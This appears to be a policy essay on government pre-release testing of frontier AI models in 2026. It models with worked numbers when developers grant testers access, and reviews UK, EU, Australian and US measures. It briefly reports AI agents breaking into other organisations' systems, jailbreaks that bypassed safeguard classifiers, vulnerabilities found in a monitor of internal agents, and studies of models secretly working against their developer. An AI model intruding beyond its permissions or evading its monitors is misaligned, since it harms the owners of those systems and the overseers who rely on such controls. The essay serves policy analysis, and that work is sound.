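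This assumes that a restriction costs the company the same whenever it comes. It may well cost more after release, because the company has to withdraw a product people are using and may have to compensate victims. If the late restriction cost 800 instead of 500, the expected loss from refusing the test would be 0.6 × 800 = 480 for every defect that led to a restriction, nearly as much as the 500 the company would lose by accepting it. If the late restriction cost more than about 833, the company would lose less by accepting the test than by refusing it, even if B and R were both zero.

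OpenAI has some experience of discovering problems late. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and nobody knows whether a government test would have prevented the break-in. But an executive who read the complaint would probably raise their estimate of how much undiscovered defects can hurt a company.

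The adjustment helps much less in the research automation example, where access ended at a q just below 2%. Even if d were 0.6, that limit would rise only to about 4.7%. A d of 0.1 seems more realistic for a model that never leaves the company, and the limit would then be about 2.1%.

### What developers promised in 2026

In 2026, leading developers went further than agreeing to tests. In June, OpenAI proposed that the federal government be required to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not decide whether companies could deploy them, according to CSO Online (2026). In the access decision, this would remove developers' option to refuse while keeping q low. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI had presented its plan as a list of obligations when it was a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

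Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was willing to accept a higher q. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including automated research that could speed up the other risks. The Decoder reported that he also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. A company that expected to lose badly from adverse findings would be unlikely to ask for these rules, unless it thought they would hurt its rivals as much or would never become law. Anthropic's later draft bill was more cautious. According to criticism that the blogger thezvi discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it would have overridden much state law and seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model.

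In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which it could do without action by Congress. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. The pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September.

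On 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

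### How much they had delivered by December

Anthropic had kept a large part of its promise by mid-October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

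Anthropic's other evaluators had weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needed permission to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had apparently made concessions during the talks.

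OpenAI had delivered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge:

- METR will study misaligned behaviour in one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's own proposal, and the two had not yet agreed on the scope of another assessment.
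- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds and will choose which staff Apollo may interview.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

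None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the evaluators' main job in the September pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made similar criticisms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and tied them to the White House accord, whose terms fall far short of what Altman had promised.

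The accord had so far produced mostly deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim for their board committees to meet by then.

The theory of Maxwell and colleagues would predict weaker cooperation as the threat of federal law faded. OpenAI's terms fit that prediction, but Anthropic gave METR more generous access two weeks after the accord.

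### When a finding is costly

Developers can easily keep a promise of access while evaluators find little that matters. In the autumn, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, including one on automated research. According to Thezvi's October summary, METR criticized the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic therefore had little reason to regret giving METR access.

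OpenAI's willingness to cooperate has faced a harder test. After the Hugging Face break-in, it let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site for a total of six days, and they published their findings in August. It later let one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR, which published the results on 22 October. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR less than four weeks later. Access continued after two embarrassing reports, which is the best evidence from 2026 that developers will keep cooperating.

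The new agreement was narrow, however. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and had used Hugging Face as its example, according to thezvi, but OpenAI limited METR's first assessment to a single training run. This looks like minimal cooperation, though OpenAI may instead have wanted to start with something manageable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, said the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a quarrel with OpenAI, but they also know what an outsider would need to ask for.

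Anthropic has changed its promises as they became harder to keep. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for its next level of risk before it reached the current one. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully doing so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. The third version of the policy, in 2026, dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has also made real sacrifices for safety, most obviously when it delayed Mythos, but it chose to do that and no outsider could have forced it to.

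Gyges makes the same complaint about METR, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is true, but revoking it would hurt Anthropic. Six people would lose their desks, METR could tell the public, and people would wonder what METR had found. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it a weaker form of this protection. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers then know that there was something to disclose, and the excuse in Dye's theory no longer works. Transluce has no such protection for its results on internal models, the models most likely to be automating research.

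These evaluators are all private organisations, and it is unclear whether they will make government access easier or harder. A developer that can get expert criticism and public credibility from METR needs AISI or CAISI less, so B falls. But if METR is free to publish what it finds inside a company, the government will hear about serious defects anyway. That raises d, so the developer has less to gain by turning the government's testers away.

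## The case for testing by legal right

People who disagree about whether access will last still leave developers to decide whether to grant it. Supporters of compelled access want to take that decision away from developers because they think a public body should not need permission from the companies it examines, just as a bank supervisor does not need a bank's permission to read its books. If the law requires developers to hand over their models, ministers can act on an adverse finding without worrying about losing access to the next model.

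Such a right could cover only models that are about to go on sale, or also those a company keeps for its own researchers. It could apply to the model alone, or also to usage logs, internal test results and interviews with staff. A government can also take the right to inspect without the power to stop anything, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed for the United States in June 2026.

### The Commons committee's plan

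The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Five limit what the government can find out. Britain has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Three limit what the government can prevent. Controls on training, containment and the internal use of models are insufficient, the government has no power to restrict or halt deployment,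 and safeguards are weak for irreversible releases, such as models that anyone can download and copy. The other two are the lack of a definition of unacceptable harm and inadequate arrangements for liability and redress.

A power to obtain models would achieve little by itself, because the regulator would also need a definition of unacceptable risk to judge the test results against. The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, along with a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give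 independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

The Tony Blair Institute also wanted to keep AISI separate from the enforcer, partly so that developers would keep trusting it. The committee's version would reassure them less, since AISI's evidence would help to set the limits that the regulator enforces. The plan raises q and relies on the legal right of access to make up for it, so AISI could have trouble if ministers set up the regulator a year before the access powers took effect. It would spend that year asking for voluntary access to models while every developer knew that the results might be used to set limits on them.

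In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argues against a licensing regime like the one for American medicines. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the risks of AI are too varied for a single licensing body. He also expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on any such body, and would rather have the private sector do much of the verification of safety claims. This is a good argument against the committee's proposal to give one regulator the power to block a model, but a much weaker one against letting a public body examine models.

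### What ministers have said

Governments normally answer select committees within two months, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. Ministers had already explained in 2026 why they preferred voluntary testing.

In April, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Like Baroness Lloyd six months earlier, he replied that regulation should mostly apply at the point of use, while AISI builds evidence for the government's decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). For example, a hospital's regulator would oversee the AI that the hospital uses. This approach doesn't work for research automation, because the only user of an internal model is the company that built it, and no British regulator oversees how AI companies do their research.

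Ministers also point to what voluntary testing has achieved. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Commons that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including with Anthropic over Mythos.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. The government rejected the idea, and a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). This is a stronger objection to a power to ban models than to a power to test them, because what AISI learns from a test helps Britain prepare for an attack even if the attacker uses the model abroad.

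Parliament kept pressing through the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discussed problems with existing protections, including the issue of testing by regulators before AI reaches the market. Its 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on both AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). By October the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

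On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the same cyber bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. A security company's policy director warned that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident" (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government would learn from these reports what had already gone wrong, but they would not give AISI a model to test before release.

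Burnham's statement to MPs on 30 November was the closest thing to a reply in the weeks after the report. He proposed four international guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street described what he was asking companies to do in the meantime, but mentioned no penalty for those that decline.

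### Powers in Brussels, Canberra and Washington

The European Union already has a legal power to test. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The office can do this if it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

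This power allows investigations but doesn't establish routine testing of every model before release, and the Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, but provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could argue for a long time about which of these passages covers a model that automates its research. The power is also too new to judge by its results.

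Australia plans something closer to the Commons committee's design. On 10 November its government announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't allow independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments (ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The breach happened in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September. A parliamentary committee has since recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei used in his pledge, but its recommendations don't change the law (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)).

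In the United States, where most leading developers are based, testing remains voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and impose a wider moratorium until the country has safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such a moratorium would give companies a strong reason to accept compulsory tests, since they couldn't resume work until there were rules. Amodei supports a milder law, and his November essay included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among its principles for legislation (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*).

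The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Rob Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and he thinks it would be very hard to get that many for a strong bill. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Wiblin sees signs of larger majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and kill switches, but none of these would give CAISI a legal right to access models.

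### Doing only what the law requires

A common worry about compulsion is that developers would hand over only what the law specified. Testers also need help from the company's engineers, who can tell them which tools the model works best with, or point out that it failed a task because of a trivial error in the set-up. Without this help, an institute may underestimate what the model can do. It is hard to require helpfulness by law, and even defining what the company must submit is difficult. eWeek notes that any British requirement would have to settle whether tests cover only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials, network access and permission to act. A law written for the chatbots of 2023 could easily have failed to cover the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

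Supporters reply that the law would only set a minimum. A company that wants AISI's specialists to find its flaws would still get that benefit and could still help them. The minimum can also be flexible. The EU's wording about other technical means allows for methods not yet invented, and the Commons committee wants a new assessment whenever a system changes materially.

The value of a legal minimum also depends on how much developers would cooperate without it. In the earlier table of a developer's choices, minimal cooperation became the best option once q passed 0.1. A legal minimum therefore helps most where the government might act on a finding. Where findings are only advisory, developers have less to fear, and the law could damage a relationship that already works. This suggests making testing compulsory only for the most serious dangers and leaving the rest of an institute's work voluntary.

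Even then, a developer can break the law and pay the fine. In the access decision, a fine adds to R. In the research automation example, B + R was 30, p was 0.8 and C was 2,000, and access ended once q passed just under 2%. A fine of 300 would raise that limit to about 21%. If a restriction were certain to follow an adverse finding, keeping the developer cooperating would take a fine of 1,570. A fine set as a percentage of turnover may be too small when a company thinks its lead in AI is at stake. The review that Australia commissioned after the Medicare breach recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which executives would find harder to treat as a business expense.

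### The incentive not to test

A right to see a company's evidence is of little use if the company stops producing any. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a firm can pay to learn how risky its product is. Once it has done so, consumers are better off if the law requires it to disclose what it learned. But a firm has more reason to investigate if it can keep bad results to itself, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall.

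Suppose an internal safety study costs a developer 2. There is an 80% chance that the result is reassuring, in which case publishing it is worth 5, and a 20% chance that it is alarming. If the developer can keep an alarming result secret at no loss, it expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, so it does the study. Now suppose a law requires it to disclose the result, and disclosing an alarming one costs it 20. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 2 = −2, so it doesn't do the study, and the government has no result to obtain.

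Polinsky and Shavell found that the difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. The firm then gains nothing by withholding information from customers, because it pays for the harm anyway. The Commons committee's call for a clear liability regime could therefore support its call for access. But nobody could collect enough compensation to cover the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

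The problem is less serious for abilities such as hacking, which AISI can test itself if it has the model. For research automation, AISI has to rely on the company's own evidence. A developer needs some records to run its business, such as how much computing power its agents use, but it doesn't need a careful study of how much AI speeds up its projects, and a cautious lawyer might advise against starting one.

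A law could require companies to keep the raw logs and do the study by a set method, or let the institute do it. It could also reduce a developer's losses from disclosure. In the example, the developer would resume testing if its loss from disclosing an alarming result were less than 10. The Australian committee wants to extend "limited-use" protections so that regulators can't use certain information that companies must report to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. This would ease a company's fear of fines, but it would do little in the case of research automation, where the developer mainly fears that the government will slow its research.

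### What a country without large developers can demand

The Commons committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. If Parliament required a test before release, an American company could launch everywhere else first, and both British customers and AISI would be left without the model. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU, a much larger market than Britain, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

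The developer's own government may also object to testing. In 2026 the US government asked American companies not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British law requiring access would not have removed that request, and the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The Commons science committee concluded from American restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies (MLex).

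When MPs asked Narayan in July how Britain could depend less on the United States, he said Britain would build leverage gradually by securing enough essential inputs such as chips, finding more suppliers, and developing its own technology in selected fields (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He expected the results over about five years. That may be too slow, since some developers say they could fully automate AI research by 2028.

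Countries could get more leverage sooner by acting together. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). A developer can put off launching in one medium-sized country, but it would lose far more by staying out of all of them.

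Sharing testing between countries would also make compliance easier. The Australian committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If each accepted the others' tests, developers would have less reason to complain of duplication. But the countries would have to agree on what counts as a sufficient test, or companies would choose the least demanding institute.

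### Treating an untested model as failed

A government could also let developers refuse a test but treat any untested model as if it had failed. Drug regulation already works roughly this way, since a company can't sell an unapproved drug even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

In the access decision, this adds a large amount to R. Suppose a failed model faces a restriction with probability q and the developer loses C if it happens. A developer that refuses now loses R + q × C. It does better by granting access as long as

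B + R + (1 − p) × q × C ≥ 0.

That is true however severe the restriction is, provided that B and R aren't negative. Refusing the test counts as failing it, and a developer that takes it might pass. In the earlier table, with q at 0.6, the developer could expect to lose 50 by giving full access and 20 by refusing. Under the new rule, it would lose 320 by refusing.

The table's third option, minimal cooperation, cost the developer 25 with q at 0.6, so the developer would still prefer a hurried test of a weaker version to a proper test. The rule works only if the institute can declare a test incomplete and the model untested. To do that, it needs published standards for the version tested, the time allowed and the tools supplied.

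The institute would also need deadlines. If it had too few staff to test every model, some would fail because nobody had tested them. Ball's concern about political pressure applies here too, since an official could block a company's model by leaving it at the back of the queue.

A rule in a single country adds only the value of that country's market to what a developer would lose by refusing the test. In the simpler example, B + R was 30, p was 0.2, C was 500 and access ended when q rose above 0.3. If refusing would also lose the developer British sales worth 15, the limit rises to 0.45. If it would lose sales worth 100 across several countries, the developer would accept the test even if a restriction were certain to follow an adverse finding.

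The rule does not work for models that a company uses only internally. A ban on selling a model does not affect a company that never meant to sell it, so R does not change. The government would have to restrict the use of untested models inside the company, which would require knowing that they exist.

Let s be the chance that the government discovers an untested internal model. In the research automation example, an s of 0.1 raises the limit on q only from about 1.9% to 2.1%. If s were 0.8 or more, the developer would accept the test at any q. Governments could raise s by requiring companies to register large training runs and by protecting staff who report unregistered ones. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on Noahpinion, also calls for more government visibility into automated research, but warns against a new regulatory apparatus that officials or companies could misuse.

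A government that knows about a model still needs jurisdiction over the people using it. Britain could regulate the research that Google DeepMind does at its London headquarters, although the company could move some of it abroad. The research that OpenAI and Anthropic do in California is for American authorities to regulate.

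## What followed the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, American officials used export controls to take a model off the market. These controls normally govern the goods and technology that companies may supply to foreigners, and using them meant that officials did not need a new AI law. The episode is the closest so far to a direct test of the three positions, because a government restricted a model over a security finding and the developer then had to decide how far to cooperate.

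### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

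At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required it to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model, it wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

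On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The order restricted work inside the company as well as sales. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, complained to Reuters that it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from doing research and development (Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*). Unlike a sales ban, such an order could therefore disrupt the use of an internal model, if officials knew the model existed. As worded, the order also barred the British staff of AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

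### Who found the flaw

The finding came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had spoken only of a "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had taken concerns to senior officials that week.

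AISI also had an adverse finding. On launch day, the head of its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, wrote publicly that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a technique that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether AISI's work had contributed to the order (*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026), and Anthropic's later account mentions only the Amazon report. Anthropic regards universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind and Amazon's finding as minor. If it is right, the US government acted on the less serious warning. However, AISI claimed only progress, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

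Another explanation for the order is a classified test in which Mythos reportedly broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director told him this on 11 June. TechSpot described the claim as the most cited reason for the order, though no government agency had confirmed it at the time. The claim first appeared in The Economist, and its writer later corrected the version that spread online, saying the test was an authorised internal exercise, according to Tom's Hardware. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems during an exercise, but did not say that it had exploited them (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026)).

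The exercise probably took place, but its link to the order is unconfirmed. A link would be bad for voluntary testing, because it would mean that the government had restricted a model partly based on a test it could run only because it had access to the model.

### Whether the flaw or the response led to the order

The two sides disagree about what happened between Amazon's warning and the letter. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Amodei to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given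 the company only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, that the letter contained no details, and that the order was a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true if officials described the flaw in conversation and Anthropic thought it too minor to justify withdrawing the model.

Other developers would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If the flaw led to the order, they have a reason to keep flaws from the government. If Anthropic's refusal led to it, they can protect themselves by fixing flaws promptly, and q is low for any company that does. But they would then have to fix whatever worried officials, whether or not it was dangerous.

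Anthropic says its own tests showed that less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 found, as described in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in that result. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, pointed out in its newsletter *AISN #75* that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release. The newsletter argued that if people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the model might pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt government intervention in other technologies.

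### How CAISI helped to lift the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The newsletter Shopifreaks, summarising a Wired report, said the Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 after CAISI judged the safeguards robust enough.

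CAISI was not an obvious choice for this role. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order asking developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order divided the testing among several security agencies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the lead. Days later, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description of the result.

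The pessimists leave out one benefit of working with CAISI. A developer whose model is off the market needs someone the government trusts to confirm that a repair works. Testers who already know the model and the company's engineers can probably do this faster than new testers. Speed mattered for Fable 5, which Anthropic said had gone out to hundreds of millions of people. The prospect of faster confirmation raises B for any company that thinks it might face a similar order.

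The same events made CAISI more threatening to developers, though. Its agreements with them refer to voluntary improvements, but in June its verdict affected when Anthropic could sell its product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and to report malicious activity. Its access agreement with CAISI is still legally voluntary. But withholding its next model from CAISI would risk new government restrictions on its current ones, so R is now much higher for Anthropic than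 it was in May.

Anthropic publicly promised the government more cooperation than before:

- earlier access to important new models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- computing power for government testing, and teams to work on shared research
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry

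On paper, this is the opposite of minimal cooperation. But the promise of early access covers models that advance abilities "relevant to national security", and provides for testing before a broad release. Anthropic did not offer its records on research automation, or say what would happen with a model it never planned to release.

### Anthropic's case for a legal process

Anthropic obeyed the order at once but objected to how the government had made it. The company said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it did not think the June order met that standard. It also warned that if officials applied the same standard to every company, recalling models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. When the models returned, Anthropic again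 called for legal rules that would apply equally to its competitors.

Anthropic, which had just been restricted, was therefore asking for something close to the third position. The request is understandable, because a legal process could give a developer written reasons and a known standard to meet, and its rivals would face the same risk. Anthropic got none of these from the private letter it received on a Friday afternoon. Ghaffary and Eastland reported that the order also raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all.

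Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the technique lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this could help governments keep access even if they sometimes act on what they find. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of finding only a minor flaw and a 5% chance of finding a severe one. As in the earlier example, B + R is 30 and C is 500. If officials impose a restriction after one in ten findings, regardless of severity, the developer's expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 500 = 47.5. This is more than 30, so the developer refuses the test. If officials impose a restriction after every severe finding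 but never after a minor one, the expected loss is 0.05 × 500 = 25. This is less than 30, so the developer accepts.

For this to work, officials would have to accept the scale and stick to it. Anthropic plans to use it to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, but that doesn't bind any government. Scorers could also disagree. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's finding a low score, and the Commerce Department seems very unlikely to have agreed on 12 June.

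### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source said the company had started doing so before the order against Anthropic (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The government then asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of partners first. OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June.

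Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this phase, according to The Decoder. He said he had told officials that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. OpenAI also said publicly that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It complied with the request because it thought this was the best way to a wider release. GPT-5.6 reached the public in July, DW reported.

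Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it received the request within two weeks of the order against its main rival and could easily imagine consequences for refusing. The Information described limited first releases as a "new normal" for companies with advanced models.

OpenAI's experience is in one way a better test of the pessimists' argument than Anthropic's. OpenAI itself showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and they asked for limits because of its advanced capabilities, not because an outsider had exposed a flaw. An executive could reasonably blame the delay on that openness. Yet OpenAI later let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. The delay was short, however, so the episode shows only that a developer will tolerate a small C.

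### Developers' cooperation with CAISI after June

No press report from July to December appears to describe a developer cutting CAISI's access. In May, the Commerce Department had said that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers before launching it in September. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord that month, and in December they were still meeting officials to set dates for its first steps.

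The press would probably have reported a total refusal by one of these companies, but might have missed minimal cooperation, because CAISI was no longer publishing the evaluations in which a careful reader might have noticed it. The White House's August testing framework deals with hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so even full participation would reveal little about research automation.

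Developers may also have changed which agencies they cooperate with. The June executive order gave the NSA and other security agencies part of the testing, and a company might work closely with them but less with CAISI. The government as a whole would lose little, but the public might learn even less than it does now.

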